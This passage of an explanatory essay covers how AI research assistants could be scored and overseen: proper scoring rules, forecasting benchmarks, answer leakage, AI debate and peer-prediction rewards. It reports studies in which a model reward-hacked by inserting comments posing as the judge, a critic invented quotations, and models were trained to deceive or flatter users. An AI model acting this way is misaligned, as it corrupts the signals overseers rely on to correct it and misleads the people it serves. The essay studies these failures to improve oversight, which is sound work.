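When a test hides existing data, an assistant might already have seen them. Forecasting avoids this problem because the answers don't exist yet. The National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON) takes measurements at 81 field sites across the United States, and the NEON Ecological Forecasting Challenge invites anyone to predict them. Entrants forecast measurements such as lake temperature, forest greenness, and beetle and tick numbers, and state how uncertain they are. When the observations arrive, software scores the forecasts alongside simple baselines, such as the historical average for that day of the year. That average is worth including because models based on it did best in the first round of greenness forecasts.

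A common score for probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose an assistant forecasts whether the meadow bird will nest in four meadows next spring.

| Meadow | Stated probability | Did it nest? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
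| East | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
| South | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| West | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |

The Brier score is 0.50 ÷ 4 = 0.125. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. For quantities such as water temperature, the challenge uses a related score, the continuous ranked probability score. In effect, it takes the forecast probability that the value falls below each possible threshold and adds up the squared errors.

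The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster can expect its best score by stating its actual estimate. If the estimate is p and the stated probability is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the term before it is smallest when q = p. If the assistant's estimate is 0.6, its expected score is 0.24 if it states 0.6 and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

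Some sensible-looking scores don't reward honest probabilities. For example, developers might penalize the assistant by the distance between its stated probability and the outcome. If the assistant believed a claim was 60% likely to be true, reporting 0.6 would give an expected error of 0.48, while reporting certainty would give only 0.40. Training on that score would teach the assistant to exaggerate its confidence. Reviewers who prefer confident reports can have a similar effect, so a proper scoring rule is a better training signal than their approval.

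But the rule rewards the assistant for being honest only about whatever is used to score its answer. If archaeologists can't dig and instead vote on whether a mound was a village, the assistant will score best by estimating how they will vote.

### From a score to a reward

Developers can use any of these scores as a reward signal. Suppose the assistant reconstructs the same invented past four times and gets CE scores of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. One common training method subtracts the average, here 0.1, from each score, leaving rewards of +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. Over thousands of invented pasts, the assistant should learn which choices tend to produce accurate curves. For the Brier score, developers would reverse the sign, because lower is better.

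A score can improve while something it doesn't measure stays poor. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained AI models to imitate the ocean in a simulation of the preindustrial climate. They then tested the models on a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit produced different seasons. The models reproduced the broad pattern of change near the surface but underestimated its size, and they missed slow changes in the deep ocean. Subel and Zanna also compared versions from different stages of training. Versions with smaller average errors in the training climate didn't necessarily respond better to the new one, so a developer who looked only at the training score could easily choose the wrong version.

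The researchers could see the problem in this case because the answers were known. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well skill carries over to a task that can't be scored.

Delay is another problem. An invented past can give a score within minutes, and a lake forecast within days. Results for NEON's beetles take months because technicians have to sort and identify the insects. A weekly forecast gives 520 rounds of feedback in the time a ten-year forecast gives one. Developers in a hurry will therefore train mostly on questions with quick answers. The assistant may train on thousands of forecasts of next week's water temperature without ever training on whether a bird population recovers over a decade. By the time a ten-year result arrives, developers will have replaced the assistant many times. They can still use the question to train its successor, but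 only if the successor hasn't already read the answer.

*ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for climate models, including AI ones, focused on regional temperature and rainfall in 2050. Projections for 2050 can't be scored yet, so the researchers reserve all observations after 2015 for testing and require AI models to train only on earlier ones. In an idealised calculation, adding the years from 2015 to 2025 roughly halved the variance of the estimate of mid-century warming, so the observations should be quite informative. But one decade contains a lot of chance variation, and the researchers treat matching those observations as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a projection to 2050.

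### On foot in the Nazca desert

Archaeologists can sometimes get an answer sooner by going to look. The Nazca geoglyphs are ancient figures of people, animals and objects on the desert surface of southern Peru. Researchers had found 430 of them over nearly a century. Sakai, Sakurai and colleagues then ran an image-recognition model over the whole region, as they describe in *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs*. Archaeologists screened the model's suggestions and kept 1,309 candidates to check on the ground and by drone, according to National Geographic's *How hundreds of mysterious Nasca lines have been uncovered*. Six months of work revealed 303 new figures, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *See Newly Discovered Nazca Drawings That Depict Llamas, Human Sacrifices and More*.

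Kowatek's *AI discovers hundreds of ancient Nazca drawings in Peruvian desert* breaks down the new figures and reports that nearly 1,000 candidates still awaited inspection. The number surveyed and the last row of the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates kept after screening | 1,309 |
| Candidates surveyed | Somewhat over 300 |
| New figures confirmed | 303 |
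| – flagged individually by the AI | 178 |
| – found within a group that the AI had flagged | 66 |
| – the rest | 59 |

Only 178 of the 303 figures were individual candidates, so roughly half of the 300 or so surveyed candidates were real. Comparing all 303 figures with the candidates would wrongly suggest that the AI was almost always right. The rate of roughly half is also a joint result for the AI and the archaeologists, who had already thrown out its less convincing suggestions.

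The success rate also doesn't measure what the AI missed. The field teams found 125 figures that it hadn't flagged individually, including 59 that apparently weren't in a flagged group either. The teams could find these only because they were on site. The archaeologist Karsten Lambers warned that the method was more likely to find the more visible geoglyphs, "the low hanging fruits". Fainter ones in places the teams didn't visit aren't counted in any of these numbers.

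To estimate the misses, someone has to look where the AI saw nothing. Suppose a desert has 10,000 squares, the AI flags 100, and field teams find a figure in 50 of them. They then visit 100 of the other 9,900 squares at random and find one more. The best estimate is that the AI missed 99 figures, which means that it found only

50 ÷ (50 + 99) = 34%

of them. This estimate is very rough, because one find in 100 visits is compatible with anything from about three missed figures to more than 500. A useful figure would take many more walks across empty desert.

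The missing visits also affect training. If developers reward the AI for the share of its candidates that are real, it will score best by flagging only the most obvious ones. A proper scoring rule won't fix this if teams visit only the sites with high stated probabilities, because the low probabilities given to faint figures will never be scored. Visiting some sites at random would at least give every stated probability a chance of being scored.

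### Answers the assistant has already read

All of this assumes that the assistant doesn't already know the answers, which is hard to guarantee for a language model. The dispute about missing tree rings would be an excellent test if the answer were new to the assistant. Researchers could show it only what people knew in 2012 and ask whether the Alpine pine calendar was missing a year. But the radiocarbon result came out in 2014 and probably appears many times in current models' training data, so a correct answer could come from either good reasoning or memory.

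*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) describes two ways for answers to leak: through the training data and through web searches during the test. Removing the original paper isn't enough, because the result may also be in lecture slides, Reddit posts and transcripts of talks. Climate data withheld for testing can leak in the same ways. An assistant with internet access could download the thermometer readings it was supposed to predict, and even one without access will have learned from its training data that the twentieth century got warmer. ClimateBench's rule of training only on data from before 2015 makes sense for a model built from temperature maps, but a language model's training data includes years of later news about record heat.

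One remedy is to score new questions separately from old ones. Wang and colleagues tested their climate-science agents on 320 problems and scored those from 2025 separately from those dated 2000 to 2024. This protection is short-lived, because a model released in late 2026 may well have been trained on text about the 2025 problems too.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that is newer than the model's training data. Researchers could take the notes, code and meeting records of a completed project, cut them off partway through and see how well an agent continues the work. These would be real research problems that require the judgement an invented past leaves out, and the researchers would know how each project turned out.

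Few questions have been settled since a model's training data ended, especially in sciences where answers come slowly. If there are 30 such questions in archaeology and the assistant gets 21 right, its score is 70%, give or take about 16 percentage points. That margin is too wide to distinguish a good assistant from a mediocre one. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing older models, because more research has been finished since their training data ended. But newer models may make different mistakes. Abram adds that papers from different months can differ in difficulty, so a lower score on recent questions isn't proof that the assistant had memorised the earlier ones.

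The known answer may also be wrong. A test written in 2025 would probably have given 14,500 years as the age of Monte Verde, and an assistant that doubted the date for good reasons would have lost marks. Abram sees the same risk in tests that ask an AI system to reproduce published results, since a system that corrects an error in a paper would fail.

Abram's other suggestion is to build problems with a planted answer, for example by putting a mistake into a paper and asking the system to review it. A new pseudoproxy experiment is a problem of this kind, and an assistant can't have already read the answer because the simulation is new. Developers can produce thousands of these simulated pasts, so they should probably use them for most of the training and keep the few finished research questions for testing. Once an assistant has trained on a finished question, its answer to that question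 is only weak evidence of its ability.

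## Using AI systems to check AI systems

Tests with known answers show how far to trust an assistant in general, but somebody still has to decide whether to believe its report on the meadow bird. An ecologist may be unable to judge forty pages of analysis as a whole. But if she knew the conclusion depended on one step, such as whether a farmer had drained a certain meadow by 1998, she could probably judge that step. Another AI system might be able to find it for her.

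Using AI systems to check other AI systems is the main idea behind scalable oversight. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with software. One AI system writes a long program, and another objects that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function line by line, the second disputes one line, and the disagreement narrows to which version of a code library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

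If the person's verdict is also the reward signal, training discourages the writer from making any mistake that the critic could find and explain. Training on approval alone doesn't discourage mistakes that reviewers can't see.

### Three training methods from 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and that a person then judge which gave the most true and useful information. The two are usually copies of one model. Training makes statements like the winner's more likely and statements like the loser's less likely, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

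*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduced recursive reward modelling. A reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate new work, and developers train an assistant to produce work with high predicted ratings. That assistant then helps people rate the work of the next one, which tackles harder tasks. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), only the first assistant in the series learns from human feedback alone. In the meadow bird example, an assistant that finds errors in code could help ecologists rate a second assistant that writes whole analyses.

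In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to the current model and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses M for the model and Amp(M) for a person answering with M's help, so that each round is

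new M = a model trained to imitate Amp(M)

| Method | What learns | From what signal |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Both debaters | The judge's choice of winner |
| Recursive reward modelling | A reward model, then an assistant | Ratings that people give with the previous assistant's help, then the reward model's scores |
| Iterated amplification | One model | The answers a person reaches with the current model's help |

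In recursive reward modelling and amplification, an early mistake can spread. If a code-checking assistant misses that an analysis treats blank entries as zeros, ecologists who rely on it may approve analyses with that error, and the next assistant will learn from those approvals to repeat it. Most of the recent experiments with judges are about debate.

### When debate favours the truth

Irving and colleagues hoped debate would work because they thought it was harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. They also drew an analogy to computer science, where a judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle problems in NP, the class where a right answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. If the same judge instead hears a debate in which both sides argue perfectly, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

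In theory, the part of a debate transcript that a judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). For example, debaters who halve the disputed part of an argument in each round need only ten rounds to get from 1,024 steps to one.

Results like these depend on a few assumptions:

- The argument breaks into steps, and the truth of the steps settles the conclusion.
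- When a step is false, the honest side can find it.
- The judge decides the last step correctly.
- Training continues until both sides argue about as well as they can.

The assumption about finding the false step was a problem early on. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives conditions under which the side with the right answer scores higher on average, even with limited computing time. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the debaters must then write out the whole argument in detail, which loses much of the convenience of examining only one step.

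### Flaws that neither side can find

The trouble is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and Beth Barnes described it in 2020 with an example about prime numbers. Take a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and assert that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but the honest one can only guess which. If the dishonest debater splits the chosen range into ten again, and so on for six rounds, the chance of guessing right all the way down is

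(1/10)⁶ = one in a million

and the judge will almost always see a last step that is perfectly true.

Something similar could happen with a temperature reconstruction. Suppose it shows the year 900 as so warm that glaciers known to have been growing then should have melted. The reconstruction must be wrong, but the error could be in any of a thousand tree-ring records or in how the assistant combined them. If the critic picks a record that turns out to be fine, the critic loses the debate.

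Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to stop requiring the critic to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, one AI system (the prover) splits its claim into subclaims, and the other (the estimator) only says how probable they are. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It splits that subclaim in turn, and this continues until a person judges a subclaim that is small enough. Leaving aside a small payment at the start, the prover's reward in each round is proportional to

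s × (outcome − estimate)

where s is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if it called it too high, and 0 if it accepted it. The outcome is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the last round the outcome is the person's verdict. In earlier rounds, a program draws true or false for each new subclaim, using the estimator's own probabilities, and works out whether the claim follows. This penalises an estimator that contradicts itself from one round to the next. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and later rounds count for more.

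In the prime number example, the estimator can assume that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with each equally likely. It then assigns a probability of 0.9 to each assertion that a range has no factor, and zero to the claim that the number is prime. The prover can pick a range that has no factor and object that 0.9 is too low, but this gains it only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so it no longer benefits from obfuscation.

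The drawback is that the estimator can also cast doubt on a correct argument by being slightly pessimistic about many of its parts. An honest prover therefore has to choose arguments that survive small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong. A correct argument that is too delicate will lose. They accept this because the method can't tell a delicate true argument from a delicate false one. In July 2026 they corrected an error in their main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. The corrected result still covers only the average over many questions, and in the proof the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the prover can use only a handful at a time.

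Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a simpler method that works for each individual question. The critic may either challenge a subclaim or show that the whole argument is too sensitive to single subclaims, in which case the defending system loses at once. Their example is a vote among published papers, which is easy to adapt to the meadow bird. Suppose the defender claims that most of 90 sound studies found that the insecticide harms meadow birds, and lists 60 that did. If the claim about the majority is false, at least 15 of the 60 must be wrong. A critic that checks one of them at random has a chance of

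15 ÷ 60 = 1/4

of finding a bad one, and a critic that checks ten has a chance of about 1 − (3/4)¹⁰ = 94%. This argument has ρ = 4. If the defender lists only 46 studies, a single bad one is enough to overturn the majority, so ρ = 46 and the critic can object to the argument itself.

In an argument with d layers, the chance of reaching a false step falls to 1/ρᵈ, which is one in 64 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. Li and colleagues prove that no method that uses human judges only for yes-or-no answers can do substantially better.

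### What judges do in practice

The proofs assume that the judge gets the last step right, and only experiments can show how often real judges do. In the first experiment, in 2018, Irving and colleagues gave an image classifier six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments up to 2024 and describes their results as mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it didn't help consistently when the judge could see everything. Scientific reviewers can usually see everything, since they can open the data themselves.

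Newer experiments with people compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and made sure that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges weaker than the debaters. The table shows the share of correct verdicts before and after.

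| Judge and claims | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| People, science and technology | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | 85% → 90% | Not tested |

The rise from 41% to 58% may have left these judges little better than chance, since guessing would give 50% and the margin of error, with roughly a hundred judges in each condition, is about ten percentage points. They also started lower than the consultancy group, which left more room to improve. The results are more encouraging in a larger pool, which adds judges who went on to discuss the debate in groups. There, 61% were right, as were 74% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining several people's verdicts by a weighted vote gave 65%. Larger panels of AI judges didn't do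 significantly better than small ones, probably because AI judges tend to make the same errors, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports.

Rhetoric can also sway human judges, whichever side is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side's speeches had been rewritten to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim for readers to anchor on. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues had kept only the rewritten speeches that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training an AI debater would involve much the same selection, since training reinforces whatever wins.

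Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The difference may have little to do with order. There were only four stories, and each kept the same order throughout, so two of them may have been easier.

People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. The difference could have arisen because the physical evidence in these stories happened to point at the culprit, so it might not give archaeologists a reason to trust debates about potsherds more than debates about why villagers left.

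*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic is useful. Weaker AI models judged stronger ones' answers to programming and logic problems. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so a single critique was enough. Five pairings is a small sample, but the conditions make sense. The first is hard to apply in paleoclimate, because nobody can measure whether a critic is better than a paleoclimatologist at recognising a wrong temperature for the year 900.

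### Training with a critic

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. An exception is *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), whose title states its result. The most informative training experiment so far is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). Reward hacking means that a model learns to exploit errors in its reward signal, and RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies that signal.

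Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They had the right answers but used them only to measure progress. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. The model had learned, among other tricks, to insert comments that pretended to come from the judge. With a critic, trained at the same time to argue that the solution was wrong, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there. The peaks were 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers, so the critic recovered

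(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. The steadiness matters more than the two percentage points. Developers who train an assistant on questions about the distant past can't see when its accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't require them to stop at the right moment.

In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Only a word limit stopped this. A limit of 150 words or less leaves little room to explain subtle errors, which are common in ecology. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues consider it an open question whether the benefits would carry over to subjects without checkable answers.

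No AI company seems to have reported using debate between AI systems in production. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) mention in passing, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, that there is no documented case at the leading laboratories, but companies don't publish everything they do. The closest example is probably *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), whose developers trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and added a check on whether the reported faults were real. Li and colleagues call this kind of training debate-like. It applies to mathematical proofs, where a gap is either there or not. There seem to be no published debate experiments in archaeology, ecology or paleoclimate.

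### Debating the meadow bird

A hypothetical debate can at least show where a real one in ecology would end. The assistant defends its claim that the insecticide caused the decline, and splits the claim into four parts: the birds declined by half, they declined more in sprayed meadows, chicks in those meadows had less food, and no other difference between sprayed and unsprayed meadows explains the larger decline.

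The critic challenges the last part of the assistant's argument, because farmers who spray often drain their land too. The assistant responds with data from 60 meadows that it says stayed wet. Bird numbers fell by 45% in the 30 sprayed meadows and by 15% in the 30 unsprayed ones. The critic replies that the assistant used a land-use map from 1998 and that farmers drained some of the sprayed meadows later. The ecologist checks the 2010 map and finds that four of the sprayed meadows had been drained. Without them, the decline in the sprayed meadows is 40%, which weakens the assistant's argument but does not refute it.

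The critic then objects that nobody recorded which meadows were sprayed, and that the assistant inferred this from local sales figures. The assistant finds farm records for 12 of the remaining 26 sprayed meadows, and 10 of the 12 mention the insecticide. The table lists some of the points where the argument might stop after that.

| Last step | What the judge has to do | Can data settle it? |
|---|---|---|
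| The code treats blank counts as missing | Read a line of code | Yes |
| Farmers drained four of the meadows after 1998 | Compare two maps | Yes |
| Ten of 12 farm records mention the insecticide | Read 12 records | Yes |
| The 12 farms are a fair guide to the 14 without records | Consider why some farmers kept records | Only partly |
| A study of chick food in the next county applies here | Decide how alike the counties are | Only partly |
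| The gap between 40% and 15% is too large to blame on farmers having sprayed the poorer meadows | Decide how much an uncontrolled comparison counts | No |

The debate was useful because it exposed the four drained meadows, which the ecologist would probably have missed in forty pages, and reduced the disagreement to a few short questions. But two competent ecologists could answer the last three questions differently. If ecologists also tend to give too much weight to uncontrolled comparisons, an assistant trained on their verdicts will learn to steer its debates towards such comparisons.

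The ecologist also has to combine the answers about individual steps into a judgment about the whole conclusion. Suppose the assistant's conclusion needs all three of the uncertain steps to be right, and she gives each a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that the conclusion fails could be anywhere from 10%, if the three would all fail for the same reason, to 30%, if they never fail together, and she can't learn from the debate where in that range it falls.

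### Harder to check than human research

Bowkis and colleagues think both problems are serious for existing scalable oversight methods. Splitting a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But some parts will remain matters of judgement, and the methods assume that one person can judge each part correctly. The methods also lack a satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that are related to one another.

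Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making AI safe. Each generation of agents would help estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are honest, but argues that the estimate could still be disastrously wrong because errors in the agents' work may be harder to spot than errors in human work. It gives five reasons, most of which also apply to field sciences.

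In any science, training agents on reviewers' opinions selects for work that reviewers approve of. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model. In archaeology, an assistant might write a flawless description of a site's pottery and attach it to another site with the same name. A reviewer who is used to checking students' work for weak reasoning might not think to look for that.

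The agents' errors are likely to be related, since the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. The errors are probably even more closely related in paleoclimate, where assistants would also draw on the same few public archives. A large volume of reports makes these links harder to notice and leaves reviewers less time for each report. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, scored on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. The ecologist with 24 analyses to read each morning might welcome this, but the condensed version would preserve any mistake that all 24 shared.

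The remaining reason is that research on very advanced AI may involve arguments that people can't follow at all. This seems less of a worry for field sciences. A statistical method may be too complicated for most archaeologists, but the claims are about villages, canals and birds, which people understand.

The difficulty of combining evidence about AI safety carries over almost unchanged to these sciences. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe. If the papers were independent, the risk would look very small, but if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong together. Ten temperature reconstructions from the same trees could also share an error. Reviewers can share a bias too, and some connections between studies are hard to see in advance. Choosing a few key studies makes the evidence easier to combine, but the conclusion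 then depends heavily on who chose them.

Prover-estimator debate partly answers this criticism, because its corrected definition of stability allows for subclaims that fail together. But the limit it sets is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. If there is a 20% chance that all the trees followed rainfall, every reconstruction has at least a 20% chance of being wrong, and an argument with ρ = 4 guarantees only that the conclusion has at most an 80% chance of being wrong. Someone also has to estimate the 20%, which requires judgement about the trees.

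Outside AI safety, agents mostly don't have to get their research right the first time. Bowkis and colleagues accept that most sciences correct their undetected errors through repeated testing, quickly in physics and less reliably in psychology. They think AI safety can't depend on this, and that agents there would have to be right the first time, because an overly optimistic estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, with potentially catastrophic results. If the accepted age of Monte Verde is wrong, archaeologists have spent nearly thirty years with a wrong date, but they can still replace it. Debate doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be useful to archaeologists, as long as it catches more errors than reviewers do alone and costs less than it saves.

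Some errors can't be corrected later. If an assistant wrongly reports that a building plot contains no ancient remains, the builders may destroy them when they dig the foundations. If it blames the wrong chemical for the decline of a rare bird, the species may die out while the government enforces a useless ban. In cases like these, field scientists are in much the same situation as AI safety researchers, though with less at stake, and a debate between AI systems is a poor substitute for inspecting the site.

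Field sciences also have an advantage in testing these methods. Bowkis and colleagues recommend trying them on questions that experts can answer but the judges can't. The Nazca candidates that archaeologists have already checked on the ground would suit this well, since only about half were real. Students who have never seen a geoglyph could judge debates about those candidates from the photographs, and researchers could count how often the right side won.

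## Rewarding agreement, coherence and rubric scores

A debate between AI systems still needs a judge who can settle the last step, and perhaps nobody will ever be able to determine why the people of the mound village left. Some researchers think developers can still train an assistant on such questions, because the reward signal doesn't have to contain the answer as long as honest and careful work tends to score higher than the alternatives. Developers could base the reward on how an answer compares with other answers, how well a set of answers fits together, or how well a report meets written criteria.

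Even if such a score has known faults, it may be an improvement on reviewers' approval, which developers would otherwise fall back on.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

In the crudest form of rewarding agreement, developers ask a model the same question many times and treat the most frequent answer as correct. An assistant then gets more reward for giving that answer, even when it has good grounds for disagreeing.

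Peer prediction is a family of methods designed to avoid this. They score people's answers against other people's answers in such a way that each person expects to do best by being honest. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Everyone answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer then earns

information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

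where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 100 ecologists say whether drainage or an insecticide did more to reduce the meadow bird. Thirty choose drainage, but the group had predicted only 20:

drainage: ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.41

insecticide: ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.13

The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than people expected. This makes sense if the 30 know, for example, that farmers drained some meadows after 1998, and also know that most of their colleagues haven't heard. A majority vote would have rewarded the other 70.

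A second score keeps the predictions honest. It is zero for an exact prediction and negative otherwise, so an ecologist who predicted 20% for drainage loses a little:

0.30 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.30) + 0.70 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.70) = −0.03

Honest answers have higher expected scores because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that either 20% or 60% of ecologists blame drainage, and at first considers these equally likely. An ecologist who blames drainage herself should then consider 60% three times as likely as 20%, so she expects half of her colleagues to agree with her. One who blames the insecticide expects only a third to choose drainage. Each therefore thinks the group underestimates how common her own answer is. If the group is large and everyone else is honest, the two ecologists' expected information scores are as follows.

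| | Says drainage | Says insecticide |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it was drainage | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Believes it was the insecticide | −0.28 | 0.05 |

The general result needs several conditions:

- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how common each opinion might be, although whoever runs the scoring doesn't need to know them.
- Each person's opinion is an independent draw from the overall distribution of opinions.
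- People with different opinions expect different things of the group.
- The group is large.
- Everyone else answers honestly.

Because of the last condition, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. There can be other equilibria, since if all 100 ecologists say the opposite of what they believe and predict accordingly, they earn the same scores as they would by being honest.

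### Language models as the respondents

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied the truth serum to a small language model. They gave it true-or-false questions together with a user's opinion, and sampled 64 responses to each question. Each response contained an answer and a prediction. They treated the 64 responses as the group and used their scores as the reward. Training reduced the share of test questions on which the user's opinion changed the model's answer from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training did not use the correct answers.

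This is a promising result for assistants like the one in the Atlantic assessment, which most of the scientists found sycophantic. But the test had only 100 questions, on subjects such as world capitals and common myths, and the model could already answer most of them correctly and only had to keep to its answers. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that their method draws out the model's own belief, which may not be correct. An assistant trained this way might report its actual belief about the year 900 and still be wrong.

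The training can also fail altogether. In two runs, one of which left out the score for predictions, the responses collapsed onto a single answer. Once all 64 responses agree and confidently predict that agreement, each scores zero, so the scores give no signal for further training.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version in which the participants make no predictions. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert has just read earns

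ln P(other answer, having read this one) − ln P(other answer)

If one assistant's report on the mound raises the probability the expert assigns to a second assistant's report from 10% to 25%, the first assistant earns ln(2.5) ≈ 0.92. The idea is that real knowledge of the site, unlike invented findings, helps predict what other informed analysts will write.

The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answer deceptively. They then retrained it on peer-prediction scores from an expert with 135 million parameters, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly worked less well. In other tests, direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when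 the models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

Qiu and colleagues explain this surprising pattern by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the case alone has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps more and a lying one does more damage. The pattern is encouraging if assistants become more capable than their reviewers, but it varies a lot by subject. The table shows the correlation between average scores and average accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

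| Subject | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The question of why people left a village is probably closer to the humanities than to physics. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception less well outside the sciences because starting beliefs differ more there.

### When most of the group is wrong

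Honest answers are of limited use if most of the group believes the same false thing. Suppose 100 assistants examine the trees on dry ground. Ninety report a warm century, and the other ten notice that the rings followed rainfall. If the group had predicted 85% and 15%, the scores are

warm century: ln(0.90 ÷ 0.85) = 0.06

rainfall: ln(0.10 ÷ 0.15) = −0.41

and training would discourage the ten assistants that were right. The minority wins only when it is larger than people expected. Since language models tend to make the same errors, a group of them could easily be in this position.

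Qiu and colleagues found something similar with deliberate deception. In one test with four participants, the expert favoured honest answers when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers when two or three were. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three participants were deceptive.

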